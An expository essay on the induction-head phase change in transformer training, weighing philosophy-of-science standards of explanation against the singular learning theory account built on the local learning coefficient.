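# The induction head phase change as a sequence of developmental stages: explanation or redescription?

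## Induction heads and the bump in the training loss

An induction head is a component of a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, that continues repeated text. If the name "Dursley" has already occurred in a passage and its first letter comes up again, an induction head raises the probability of the letters that followed last time. Transformers acquire these heads during a short stretch early in training. During that stretch, the loss curve, which tracks prediction error, shows a small bump, and the model becomes much better at using earlier text to predict later text. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, treated these changes as one event, which they called a phase change. The event has attracted so much study because researchers can trace a change in the loss curve to identifiable parts of the network. The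 group, based at the AI company Anthropic, knew of no earlier case of this in machine learning.

### Tokens, loss and attention heads

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The loss at that position is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next, so a probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 nats and a probability of one in a hundred gives 4.6. At each training step, an optimiser computes the average loss on a batch of text and slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to lower that loss. The curve of loss against training steps usually falls steeply at first and then flattens.

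A transformer keeps a vector at each position and passes it through a stack of layers. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, compare this vector, the residual stream, to a shared memory because each layer adds to it instead of replacing it. Multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers transform the vector at each position separately, while attention heads carry information from one position to another.

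An attention head performs two operations, which use different learned weights. The first determines where the head reads. The head computes a query vector at the current position and a key vector at every position up to and including it, takes the dot product of the query with each key, and converts the results into attention weights that sum to one. In the second operation, it uses those attention weights to average a value vector from each position, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. All heads in a layer read the same stream at the same time, so a head can use another head's output only if the other head is in an earlier layer.

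### The induction circuit at work

Olsson and colleagues illustrated the behaviour with the opening of the first Harry Potter novel, where the name "Dursley" recurs. Suppose that its tokens are "D", "urs" and "ley", and that the model has read the name once and has just reached a second "D". Many English words begin with that letter, so general knowledge of the language gives little help in predicting the next token. The induction circuit predicts "urs" from the name's earlier appearance in the passage.

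At the first "urs", a previous-token head in an earlier layer has already attended to the preceding token, "D", and written a record of it into the residual stream. The stream at that position therefore encodes both the current token, "urs", and the previous one, "D", in separate directions.

At the second "D", an induction head in a later layer computes a query that encodes "D". Its keys read from the directions the previous-token head writes to, so each key encodes the token *before* its position. The query matches the key at the first "urs", so most of the attention weight goes there. The value vector at that position encodes "urs" itself, and the head's output raises the probability of "urs" as the next token. One position later, the same steps produce "ley". In general, the circuit completes the sequence [A][B] … [A] with [B], whatever A and B are. It does not need a stored table of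 which tokens tend to follow which, so it works even on sequences of random tokens.

A single layer of ordinary attention cannot do this. The match requires a key at "urs" that depends on the preceding token, but the stream at "urs" contains no information about that token until a head in an earlier layer puts it there. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, note one exception from later theory, a single layer with exponentially wider vectors. The two-layer version can also be built in more than one way. In GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, Olsson and colleagues saw signs of a circuit in which the earlier head finds the previous "D" and copies its *position*, and the induction head then attends to the token after it.

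### Three scores

Researchers follow the circuit through training with three measurements. The in-context learning (ICL) score applies to the whole model:

ICL score = average loss at the 500th token − average loss at the 50th token

In-context learning here means using earlier tokens of a text to predict later ones better, with no change to the weights. A more negative score means more in-context learning. At a score of −0.4 nats, the geometric mean of the probability the model gives the correct token is about one and a half times as high at position 500 as at position 50. Olsson and colleagues acknowledge that the two positions are somewhat arbitrary, but report that other choices lead to the same conclusions.

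The prefix-matching score measures how much of its attention a single head places, on average, on the tokens that followed earlier occurrences of the current one. To compute it, Olsson and colleagues generated 25 random tokens and repeated the sequence four times. Because the tokens are random, only the repetition can guide the head. They counted a head as an induction head if it scored well on this test and its output also raised the probability of the token it attended to. This definition describes the head's behaviour, not the mechanism that produces it.

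The previous-token score is the average attention that a head gives, on ordinary text, to the token immediately before the current one. A high score marks a head as a candidate for the first half of the circuit. Both head scores measure where a head attends, not whether the model's predictions depend on it. To test that, researchers remove the head and measure how much worse the predictions get, a procedure called ablation.

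### What changed together

Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers, each trained once, and ablated attention heads more than 50,000 times. The small models had one to six layers, some with attention only and some with MLPs too. The "full-scale" series ranged from 13 million to 13 billion parameters. For the small models, they saved 200 snapshots over about 10 billion tokens of training. For the large ones, they had only 14 or 15, spaced at doubling intervals.

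Four changes occurred together in every model with more than one layer, and none of them occurred in one-layer models. In-context learning rose from less than 0.15 nats to roughly 0.4. Heads with high prefix-matching scores appeared. The loss curve showed a bump, a period of visibly faster improvement and the only part of training where the curve was not convex. The group also recorded each snapshot's loss on 10,000 individual tokens and projected these lists onto their two main directions of variation, where the path of training turned sharply.

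Per-token losses on the Harry Potter passage show that, after the bump, the models predicted the ending of "The Dursleys" far better, since the name had appeared earlier. But they became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier instances of "Mrs". This error is good evidence of copying from context, since a general improvement in language modelling would be unlikely to produce it.

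Olsson and colleagues put the window at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens in their main argument, but at about 1 to 3 billion in their description of the small models. They set its edges by how fast the ICL score was changing, so the jump in that score inside the window is partly a matter of definition, though the agreement of the other measurements is not.

### The six arguments and their grading

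The group hypothesized that induction heads, including looser versions that match similar tokens as well as identical ones, account for most in-context learning in large transformers. The co-occurrence just described was the first of their six arguments. For the second, they altered the architecture so that a single layer could perform induction, and the improvement in in-context learning shifted along with the formation of the heads.

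The third argument, which the paper considers its strongest, rests on ablation. The test runs the model once to record every head's attention weights, then runs it again with one head's output set to zero and all the attention weights held at their recorded values. In small attention-only models, almost all in-context learning came from induction heads. Removing most other heads increased it, apparently because a model that is worse at ordinary prediction has more to gain from context. Freezing the attention weights limits what the test can find. A previous-token head contributes by shaping where later heads attend, and the test preserves that contribution, so the ablations are much more informative about the second half of the circuit than about the first.

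The fourth argument uses examples from a 13-billion-parameter model, where some heads that pass the random-token test also perform more abstract tasks. One attended to the matching word across English, French and German versions of a sentence. Another handled lines such as "June lion: 0" and "blue cherry: 3", where the label depends on whether the line pairs a month or a colour with an animal or a fruit. It placed about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the right type. These hand-picked examples make the hypothesis plausible but don't measure how much such heads contribute.

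The fifth argument is mechanistic. In small attention-only models, the group could read the copying algorithm off the weights, so such heads should help with later tokens. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, checked this independently in a comment published with the paper. In a two-layer model, he replaced the previous-token head's attention with an exact "attend one back" rule and recovered 99% of the loss increase that removing the head would have caused. A simple rule for the induction head recovered about 65%, and a further 10% once it could also match on two preceding tokens. The textbook description therefore fits the previous-token head almost perfectly but captures only most of what the induction head does. The sixth argument is an extrapolation from the similarity of the curves in small and large models, which suggests that the mechanism is probably the same.

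Olsson and colleagues graded their own evidence, taking the strongest argument available for each claim:

| Claim | Small, attention only | Small, with MLP layers | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Induction heads contribute the majority | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

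No ablations were run on the large models, because the compute needed for a full set grows faster than model size. Ablations are also harder to interpret in models with MLP layers, since removing a head can disturb later neurons unrelated to its function.

### What "phase change" left open

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" uses "phase change" to mean an abrupt change in behaviour that appears both in coarse measurements, such as the loss, and in the parts of the network. It offers melting ice as a possible analogy. It does not derive the transition from any property of the model or the data, and it gives no criterion for distinguishing a true transition from a merely fast one.

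"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" does not explain why the heads form abruptly rather than gradually. It raises the possibility that models learn at this point to combine layers in general, and that induction heads are one of several results. It calls it strange that in-context learning settled at about 0.4 nats in both a two-layer model and a 13-billion-parameter one. It also supposes that the change must correspond to some very large feature of the loss landscape, the surface that gives the loss for every setting of the weights, but does not investigate that feature.

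The timing was open too. The authors saw no scheduled change in the training settings that would account for it, although in the small models the learning rate was still rising over the first 1.5 billion tokens, which overlaps the start of the window. Aoyama and colleagues have since found a regularity. If B is the number of sequences in a batch and C the length of each, induction heads begin to emerge after about

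U = T / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

training steps, where T is a constant of roughly 570,000. Doubling the batch size cuts the number of steps needed by almost a quarter, yet raises the number of tokens by about 55%. The size of the model made no significant difference between 50 million and 7 billion parameters, and predicted and observed token counts correlated at 0.986. The formula is a fit to observations: it says when the heads will appear, and leaves open why they appear suddenly.

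### Induction heads in large models since 2022

The hypothesis about large models has held up only in part, and much depends on the definition of in-context learning. Many researchers use the term for few-shot learning, the ability to perform a task after seeing a few worked examples in the prompt. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads, which carry a compact encoding of the task that the examples demonstrate. They tested 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Because heads of one kind also tend to score somewhat high on the measure for the other, they removed each kind while keeping the strongest heads of the other. In models above 1 billion parameters, removing induction heads in this way hurt few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads, while removing function-vector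 heads hurt it badly.

The ranking reversed on the ICL score. In models above 345 million parameters, removing induction heads hurt the score more than removing function-vector heads, though the margin shrank as the models grew. In models below 160 million, removing either kind had little more effect than removing random heads, which seems at odds with the strong 2022 results for small models. Training histories suggest a link between the two kinds of head. In the Pythia models, a public series with saved checkpoints, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads around step 16,000, and many of the function-vector heads had at first behaved like induction heads. Yin and Steinhardt conjecture that induction is a stepping stone to the more complex mechanism, but they did not test this by removing induction heads during training.

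Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, found the same split at 3 billion parameters. They also measured how much removing each kind of head raised the loss at each position in the text. The increase soon levelled off for function-vector heads but kept growing for induction heads. The ICL score subtracts early loss from late loss, which cancels any increase that is equal at both positions, so it is far more sensitive to induction heads. In the conventionally trained model, however, function-vector heads still mattered more, even for predicting late tokens.

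Induction heads still matter a great deal for tasks that depend on repetition or order. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that ablating every induction head reduced models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance on synthetic token sequences, and severely impaired a 3-billion-parameter model. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues, 2026) found that removing heads with high induction scores harmed the recall of items in their original order more than removing random heads did. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, describes the mechanism as more complex in larger models but the principle as the same. The 2022 claim therefore holds in a narrower form, in which induction heads do much of the copying from context in large models but are not the main source of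 few-shot learning.

The observations from small models still hold, and a later account is meant to explain them. It uses singular learning theory, Sumio Watanabe's theory of Bayesian learning in models where many settings of the weights give the same function. It divides what Olsson and colleagues treated as one event into stages, with the induction circuit forming across two of them. It is disputed whether this division explains why the change is abrupt and why it happens when it does, or restates the 2022 observations in new terms.

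## What would make the account an explanation

A redescription restates known observations in new terms and supports no further prediction, intervention or derivation. Whether the singular learning account does more than this depends on what an explanation has to do, which philosophers of science disagree about. Four of their standards (dependence, mechanism, new content and unification) translate fairly directly into things one could observe in a training run. An account can meet one of these standards without meeting another. In one case from physiology, a model got a lot right, but its makers still denied that it explained what they had set out to explain.

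### A model of the nerve impulse

In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published a mathematical model of the action potential, the electrical pulse that travels along a nerve cell. The voltage across the cell's membrane rests at about −60 to −70 millivolts, shoots up to roughly +35, then drops below its resting level. The model gives the total current across the membrane as

I = C·dV/dt + G_K·n⁴·(V − V_K) + G_Na·m³h·(V − V_Na) + G_l·(V − V_l)

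The first term is the current that charges the membrane. The others are the potassium, sodium and leakage currents, each a maximum conductance G multiplied by a driving voltage. The variables n, m and h change with voltage and time and set how much of the potassium and sodium conductance is available. Eight features of the pulse follow from the equation, including its shape, threshold and speed, and the period afterwards when the cell is hard to excite.

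The philosopher Carl Craver notes in *When mechanistic models explain* that Hodgkin and Huxley said they had chosen n, m and h to fit measured curves. They could have used one variable for sodium, but two made the fitting easier. They wrote that equations of a very different form would probably have predicted the membrane's behaviour equally well. Their equations describe how permeability changes, but not why. Bertil Hille, Clay Armstrong and others later worked out that ions pass through protein channels with gates that open and close. This explanation was slow to gain acceptance. Hille recalled that between 1965 and 1973 prominent scientists at the Biophysical Society's meetings would ask anyone who used the word "channel" to declare first that it had no mechanistic implications.

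The singular learning account relies on the local learning coefficient (LLC) as its measure of degeneracy. An LLC curve could have the same limitation as the 1952 equations. It might closely track the formation of the induction circuit without helping to explain why the circuit forms abruptly.

### Dependence

Hitchcock and Woodward (2003), in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, treat an explanation as an answer to questions about what would have happened if things had been different. The explanation uses a relation Y = g(X₁, …, Xₙ), which gives the outcome Y from the variables X. The relation is explanatory if it still holds under at least some interventions that change the outcome. An intervention here is a manipulation that affects Y only through the X variables.

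Their example is a plant whose height is a weighted sum of the water and fertiliser it receives, plus an error term. This is not a law of nature, and it fails if someone gives the plant all its water on the last day of the growing season. It still explains a little, because a gardener can use it to work out how much taller the plant would have grown with more water. A theory of plant physiology would explain more deeply, since it should still hold where the sum fails.

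By this standard, the earlier work on induction heads explains something. When Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture, the improvement in in-context learning shifted along with the formation of the heads. The formula from Aoyama and colleagues also qualifies if changing the batch size or sequence length moves the onset as predicted. But it is a shallow explanation, like the plant formula, because its constant T absorbs everything else the onset depends on.

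The singular learning account would be an explanation if it identified a further variable and correctly predicted how the bump would shift, split or vanish when an experimenter changed that variable. If the bump stayed where it was, that would count against the account. So would evidence that the LLC is only an indicator, like a barometer, which falls before a storm but can't prevent the storm if someone holds its needle still. The LLC estimate might turn where the loss curve turns because both reflect the same movement of the weights.

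This possibility is hard to rule out. The LLC is a property of the network at given weights, so an experimenter cannot adjust it without changing the rest of the network. A clean experiment would have to alter the degeneracy without changing the speed of learning in some other way. The experiments that change whether and when induction heads form bear most directly on this standard.

### Mechanism

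Craver requires more of an explanation than reliable answers about what would happen. Snell's law predicts the angle at which a beam of light bends as it enters glass, and the prediction holds when we change the angle of entry, but the law doesn't explain why light bends. Craver calls such a model phenomenal, meaning that it reproduces a system's inputs and outputs but treats the inside as a black box. A mechanistic explanation describes the system's real parts, what each does, and how their arrangement produces the phenomenon.

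Many models fall in between. A "how-possibly" model describes parts that could produce the phenomenon, without evidence that they do. A sketch has gaps, and Craver warns that words such as "encode" and "activate" can hide them. "Phase change" and "stage" can easily hide gaps too, if nobody asks what is changing.

Interpretability research fits naturally with this view. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of the field, traces its methods to the philosophy of mechanisms and describes neural networks as complex systems made up of many mechanisms. Researchers can meet much of Craver's demand when they explain the finished induction circuit, because they can locate the heads, follow what passes between them and remove them. But the bump is an event in training, and researchers can know how the circuit works without knowing how training produced it.

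To support the account as an explanation, an observation would have to tie a stage boundary to a change in particular heads and show that interfering with one part has the expected effect on the next. For example, if experimenters kept previous-token heads from forming in an earlier stage, and induction heads then failed to appear in the later one and the bump disappeared, that would be strong evidence for a mechanism of formation. A boundary would not count as explanatory if nothing identifiable changed inside the network there, or if an equally good fit to the same curve placed it somewhere else.

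*What was Hodgkin and Huxley's achievement?* disputes Craver's reading of his own example. It argues that the 1952 model deliberately leaves out molecular detail, and by doing so explains the behaviour of the whole cell as the product of many low-level events. The disagreement matters here because the LLC is also an aggregate, a single number that summarises the region around the current weights. On Craver's view, an account of the bump must name heads to be an explanation, but it need not if deliberate abstraction can explain.

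### New content

In *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (1968), Imre Lakatos judged a theory against its predecessor or rival. The standard, as given in *Science as Successful Prediction*, is "corroborated excess empirical content". The new theory has to predict more than the other did, and some of the extra predictions have to hold up.

For the bump, the predecessor is the 2022 description, which already covers the four changes that occur together. An LLC curve that turns at the same place therefore adds nothing by this standard, particularly if the researchers tuned their sampler already knowing where the bump was. The LLC estimate would add something if it marked a boundary where the loss curve is smooth, and researchers then found a specific change in the heads at that point. It would be better still to predict, before training, how many stages a new model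 will pass through and in what order.

On a looser reading, which Lakatos came to accept, a fact that was already known supports a theory if it played no part in the theory's construction. In-context learning settled at 0.4 nats in both small and large models. If singular learning theory implied that value, or even just that model size should make no difference to it, the result would be a success for the theory, although the value has been public since 2022.

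The account would fail if the only boundaries its defenders accepted were those that coincided with something already known, and they dismissed the rest as noise. It would also fail if they revised it after each surprise and never predicted one, which is the pattern Lakatos called a degenerating research programme.

### Unification

Philip Kitcher (1989), in *Explanatory Unification and Causal Structure*, argues that we cannot judge explanations one at a time. In his view, science gives understanding by deriving descriptions of many phenomena from the same patterns of argument. A pattern is an argument with blanks, together with instructions for filling them and a record of which steps follow from which. One line of a pattern might read "Organisms homozygous for A develop P", where A stands for a gene variant and P for a trait. The best set of patterns is small and yields many conclusions.

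The patterns must also be stringent, meaning hard to satisfy. Otherwise "P, therefore P" would qualify, even though it derives every accepted fact without explaining any of them.

Kitcher's sex ratio example shows why this standard can favour a theory that ignores individual causes. Over a century, a city's hospitals record about 1.04 boys for every girl. Someone asking about this ratio would not want a complete causal history of all the sperm, eggs and pregnancies involved. It is enough to say that natural selection favours equal numbers at reproductive age, and that more males than females die before then. A defender of the singular learning account could similarly argue that the path of each weight is irrelevant, because the shape of the loss landscape determines what kind of change must occur.

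To count as an explanation, the account would need a single derivation that yields the induction bump for one architecture and dataset and a different sudden change for another. It would fail if each case needed its own sampler settings, definition of a plateau and interpretation of the plateau. A pattern as loose as "the LLC estimate rose, so the model entered a new stage" would also fail, because it would fit almost any training run.

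Hitchcock and Woodward think this is the wrong sort of generality. They argue that an explanation is deeper the more it shows about the same system under other conditions, whether or not it extends to other systems. A theory that covered ten kinds of network but didn't show how to move the bump in any of them would do well by Kitcher's standard and badly by theirs.

Some interpretability researchers now apply such standards to their own field. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) propose a framework for choosing between rival explanations of a network. They draw on Bayesian accounts of explanation, on Thomas Kuhn and David Deutsch, and on the nomological tradition, in which explanations appeal to general laws. The problem is practical, since in 2024 researchers produced what looked like two valid explanations of the same model.

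Ayonrinde and Jaburi assessed four methods: clustering, sparse autoencoders (which break a network's activity down into features, only a few of which are active at once), causal circuit analysis and compact proofs. They found several virtues neglected, including simplicity, unification and general principles. A successful account from singular learning theory would be strong in these respects. But none of the four methods is for studying how structure forms during training, so the assessment doesn't apply directly to such an account.

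### New boundaries as a result in themselves

Even if the account met none of these standards and only divided the bump differently, it might still be progress. In *Entering New Fields*, the historian Friedrich Steinle describes a type of experiment that isn't driven by a specific theory. Researchers typically turn to it when they lack a theory, or even suitable concepts, for what they are seeing. They vary the conditions systematically and look for terms that reveal a regularity.

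Steinle's *Research Practice, Experiment, and Concept Formation* (2016) takes its main case from electromagnetism. In 1820 Hans Christian Ørsted found that an electric current affects a compass needle. Researchers across Europe easily reproduced the effect but struggled to describe it, because it didn't fit the familiar vocabulary of attraction and repulsion. Describing a setup of one battery, one wire and one needle could take half a page, with constant reference to the points of the compass. Much of the work that followed went into forming concepts, which Steinle distinguishes from finding laws and building theories. He gives Charles du Fay's early eighteenth-century distinction between two kinds of electricity as another case in which experiment helped form concepts.

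A division of the bump into stages could be a concept of this kind. But it may not be the only workable one, since André-Marie Ampère and Michael Faraday developed incompatible concepts from Ørsted's discovery within about a year of each other. The parallel is also inexact, because Steinle's experimenters had no theory to guide them, while the researchers who measure the LLC took that measure from a theory.

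Bogen and Woodward (1988), in *Saving the Phenomena*, give a different reason to take new boundaries seriously. They separate data, the individual readings an instrument produces, from phenomena, the stable facts researchers infer from those readings. Repeated measurements of the melting point of lead never agree exactly, because each depends on the purity of the sample, the state of the thermometer and how the observer used it. Researchers infer from these varying readings that lead melts at about 327 degrees Celsius. A theory of molecular structure can explain that figure, but it cannot explain each individual reading and does not need to.

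By this reasoning, an LLC estimate at one snapshot of one model is a piece of data, and a stage is a phenomenon only if it recurs when researchers repeat the training from a different random start. The same caution applies to the 2022 results, which come from a single training run per model.

Craver's first requirement for a mechanistic explanation is that it describe the phenomenon correctly, and he notes that explanations can fail because they mischaracterise it. If the bump contains two processes that happen to overlap, a theory of one abrupt transition fails this requirement, because no such transition occurs.

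### Could the boundaries be artefacts?

The obvious objection is that the stage boundaries are artifacts of the measurement. Researchers place them at plateaus in the LLC estimate, which depends on the settings of a sampling procedure. Other settings might move or remove a plateau, and any noisy curve has some flat stretches. The 2022 window, whose edges were set by the ICL score, had a milder version of this problem.

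Craver answered such doubts about ion channels by appealing to robustness, the idea that real parts can be detected with several devices that work in different ways and rest on different assumptions. Physiologists could record from single channels, purify and sequence the protein, alter it by mutation, block it with drugs and see it through an electron microscope. Each method has its faults, but they are unlikely to all go wrong in the same way.

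Researchers can check a stage boundary using prefix-matching and previous-token scores, ablations, and repeated runs with other random starts and sampler settings. The LLC estimate and the ICL score both derive from the model's loss, so a disturbance in the loss could make them agree. The two head scores come from attention weights, so their agreement with the LLC is stronger evidence for the boundary, provided the researchers fixed the boundaries before looking at the heads.

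Theory can also influence the earlier decision to trust an instrument. *Bogen and Woodward's data-phenomena distinction* (Schindler 2009) raised this kind of difficulty for their view, and *Data and phenomena* (Woodward 2011) restated and defended the distinction. This difficulty is more serious than usual for the LLC, because singular learning theory supplies both the proposed explanation and the reason to trust the measurement. Head scores and ablations do not depend on that theory, so their agreement is the best protection against finding stages only because the theory led researchers to look for them.

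## What singular learning theory says about learning in stages

Singular learning theory offers degeneracy as a candidate for the large feature of the loss landscape that Olsson and colleagues supposed explained the bump. Degeneracy is the extent to which the weights can vary near a given setting without changing the loss. Sumio Watanabe used the degeneracy around each good setting to derive how a Bayesian learner moves between settings as it receives more data. These moves are sudden and can come in series, so the theory looks well suited to a bump that contains more than one stage. But its theorems cover Bayesian learning, not the gradient descent used to train transformers.

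### Degeneracy as a rate of shrinking

Take a setting of the weights where the loss has a local minimum, and draw a small ball around it. Some settings in the ball have a loss within ε of the minimum. Their total volume, V(ε), shrinks as ε does, and for very small ε it follows

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient (LLC), c is a constant, and m is a whole number called the multiplicity, which equals 1 in the examples below. When λ is small, the volume shrinks slowly, so many nearby settings still qualify even under a very strict tolerance.

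In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2025) give exact values of λ for some simple loss functions of two weights. If the loss is w₁² + w₂², the settings with loss below ε fill a disc of radius √ε. Its area is πε, so λ = 1. If the loss is w₁⁴ + w₂⁴, each weight can be as large as about ε^¼, so the area scales as ε^½ and λ = 1/2.

The loss w₁²w₂⁴ is even more degenerate. It is zero along both axes, so the low-loss region is a cross. The arm along the w₂-axis has width of order ε^½, and the arm along the w₁-axis has width of order ε^¼. For small ε the second arm is much wider and determines the area, which gives λ = 1/4.

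One can read λ as half an effective number of parameters. If the loss is quadratic in all d weights, λ = d/2. A weight that has no effect on the loss adds nothing to λ, and a weight with a quartic effect adds 1/4 instead of 1/2. *Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) gives another reading, in which λ is the number of extra bits needed to specify a setting of the weights whose loss is twice as close to the minimum.

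The LLC does not measure curvature. If the loss is a·w₁² + b·w₂², the region with loss below ε is an ellipse of area πε/√(ab). Making a and b a hundred times smaller makes this area a hundred times larger, but it remains proportional to ε, so the LLC is still 1. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, does not determine the LLC either. It is zero at the origin for both w₁⁴ + w₂⁴ and w₁²w₂⁴, although their LLCs differ by a factor of two.

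When the researchers announced their transformer results in 2024, they described the LLC as "basin broadness". In their paper's appendix, they advise against this description because it wrongly implies that lowering a and b should change the LLC. This matters for the bump because if the basin around the weights merely became wider during those training steps, the exact LLC would stay the same.

### How a Bayesian learner switches regions

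A Bayesian learner does not settle on one setting of the weights. It starts from a prior, a probability density φ(w) over all settings. After n samples it multiplies this density by exp(−n·Lₙ(w)), where Lₙ(w) is the average loss on those samples, and rescales the result so that it sums to one. This is the posterior. The share of the posterior that lies in a region W is proportional to e^(−F), where

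F = −log ∫ exp(−n·Lₙ(w)) φ(w) dw, taken over W

is the region's free energy. The region with the lowest free energy holds most of the posterior.

The volume law gives an approximate value for F. The exponential is only appreciable where the loss exceeds the region's minimum, L, by no more than about 1/n. The integral is therefore roughly e^(−nL) times V(1/n), and V(1/n) scales as n^(−λ). Taking the negative logarithm gives

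F ≈ n·L + λ·log n + lower-order terms

Watanabe proved this formula under technical conditions. The first term penalises error and the second penalises complexity, and the first grows faster as the amount of data increases.

Now compare two regions, A and B. Suppose that B has a lower loss, by ΔL, and a higher LLC, by Δλ. Ignoring the lower-order terms, B overtakes A when n·ΔL exceeds Δλ·log n, which is the same as

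n / log n > Δλ / ΔL

If, for illustration, the loss gap is 0.01 and the LLC gap is 10, the ratio on the right is 1,000, and n / log n reaches it when n is about 9,100. At 8,000 samples the odds are roughly 19,000 to one in favour of A, and at 10,000 they are about 2,700 to one in favour of B. The free energies change smoothly, but the odds depend on them exponentially, so the odds go from ten to one for A to ten to one for B within only about 500 samples. This is how an abrupt change can arise in the theory without anything abrupt in the data or the model.

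With more than two regions, the posterior can pass through a series of such switches, each to a region with lower loss and a higher LLC. Hoogland and colleagues call this the singular learning process. Each switch must reduce the loss by less per unit of added LLC than the one before, because otherwise it would have happened earlier. If two regions have the same loss, the one with the lower LLC holds more of the posterior.

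### A test on a toy model

Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, tested this on a network small enough for exact calculation. The network compresses six inputs into two numbers and is trained to reconstruct all six from them. In each sample only one input is nonzero, with a value drawn between 0 and 1. The network has 18 parameters: two weights for each input, which can be pictured as an arrow in the plane, and a bias for each output.

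The group proved that certain regular polygons are critical points, where the gradient of the loss is zero. In the hexagon, all six inputs have arrows of the same length. In the pentagon, the network represents only five of the six inputs.

| Arrangement of the arrows | LLC | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | 7 | 0.06874 |
| Pentagon, positive bias on the ignored input | 8.5 | 0.06180 |
| Hexagon | 8.5 | 0.04819 |

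The hexagon fixes three parameters that are free in the pentagon, the sixth arrow's two coordinates and its bias, and this raises the LLC by 3/2. With these values, the free energy formula predicts a switch from the pentagon to the hexagon at n = 601. The group then sampled the posterior directly, using ten datasets at each sample size, and the hexagon replaced the pentagon at sample sizes between 600 and 700.

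That is a good match, and it did not require estimated LLCs, but it did depend on a lower-order term. Chen and colleagues added this term, a constant, because the prior favours small weights and the hexagon has longer arrows. Without it, the same equation gives a switch at about 445. They describe the constant terms as poorly understood in general, and nobody could calculate them this way in a larger network.

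For gradient descent, they fixed the training set at 1,000 samples and started most of the network's arrows near a square, to make each run likely to pass through critical points with high loss. The loss settled on plateaus at the values they had calculated and dropped suddenly between them. The estimated LLC jumped at each drop. Another 400 runs, started from samples of the posterior at n = 100, had plateaus at the same levels. However, fewer than ten runs in a batch of 30 had any such transition.

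Sampling and gradient descent therefore agreed on which arrangements matter and on the direction of change, but much less on the individual switches. In the transitions that Chen and colleagues recorded, gradient descent never went past the pentagon to the hexagon, the one switch that sampling had clearly confirmed. This is despite the formula giving odds of about 1,700 to one for the hexagon over the pentagon at 1,000 samples. Chen and colleagues suggest that this last move may be possible but very unlikely at any given step.

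Gradient descent did go from a square to a pentagon. The formula puts the Bayesian version of that switch at about 380 samples, but the group had trouble classifying the sampled settings below 400 samples, and they warn against giving much weight to a match there. They did not clearly confirm any single switch in both gradient descent and Bayesian learning.

Chen and colleagues propose the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, which says that when a network makes a sudden transition in training, there is a Bayesian switch between the same two regions. They do not claim that every Bayesian switch has a matching transition in training. The formula implies a Bayesian switch for most of the transitions they saw, but the analysis was inconclusive for two.

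They also offer an explanation for the agreement that does not require the posterior to influence training. The critical points of a loss function affect both where the posterior concentrates and the path gradient descent takes. The toy model therefore does not rule out that the LLC is only an indicator.

### From the posterior to gradient descent

The theory describes learning as the number of samples grows, whereas a training curve shows learning over time. No theorem connects the two. Hoogland and colleagues describe the link as an analogy that motivated their method. Wang and Murfet call the correspondence between gradient descent and the posterior a hypothesis with some theoretical and empirical support. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, notes that the theory is exact only for Bayesian learning. It also cites Khan and Rue, who derived stochastic gradient descent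 (SGD) and many other optimisers as approximations of a single Bayesian update rule. Their derivation makes the resemblance between training and Bayesian learning less surprising, but it does not show that a training run visits regions in the order the free energy formula gives.

The timing of induction heads is evidence against equating n with the amount of text a model has read so far. Dividing the same data into different batches doesn't change the posterior. But in the formula from Aoyama and colleagues, the number of tokens a model needs before induction heads emerge rises with the batch size. The quantity of data alone therefore cannot determine when the switch happens in training.

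A posterior covers every region of parameter space at once and can shift its mass between distant regions, whereas a network in training is at one point and has to move through the space between them, so a barrier or a long flat stretch can delay or stop it. The LLC is also defined at a local minimum, and weights in the middle of training are usually not at one. Hoogland and colleagues still obtained stable estimates throughout training, and they regard the reason as an open problem.

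Some recent work avoids the difficulty by applying the theory to one snapshot at a time. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) treats the neighbourhood of the current weights as a small Bayesian model, with a Gaussian prior that keeps the sampler close to those weights. This gives a well-defined object to measure at every step, whether or not training as a whole is Bayesian, but it doesn't explain why the weights move from one neighbourhood to the next.

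Two theoretical papers have tried to derive part of the link. Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, model the later part of training as diffusion through a porous material. The distance the weights travel in time t grows as t^(1/d), with

d = 2λ / d_s

where d_s, the spectral dimension, reflects how much of the low-loss region training can actually reach. From this they derive that the weights settle locally into a modified posterior, one that gives extra probability to places that are easy to reach. Their experiments on several models and datasets support the picture of slow diffusion.

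The derivation assumes large batches, weights already near a critical point, and an LLC that is roughly constant around that point. Hennick and De Baerdemacker expect the last condition to hold away from phase transitions. They also exclude early training, when the gradient dominates how the weights move. The bump is an early event and a proposed phase transition, so their result does not cover it.

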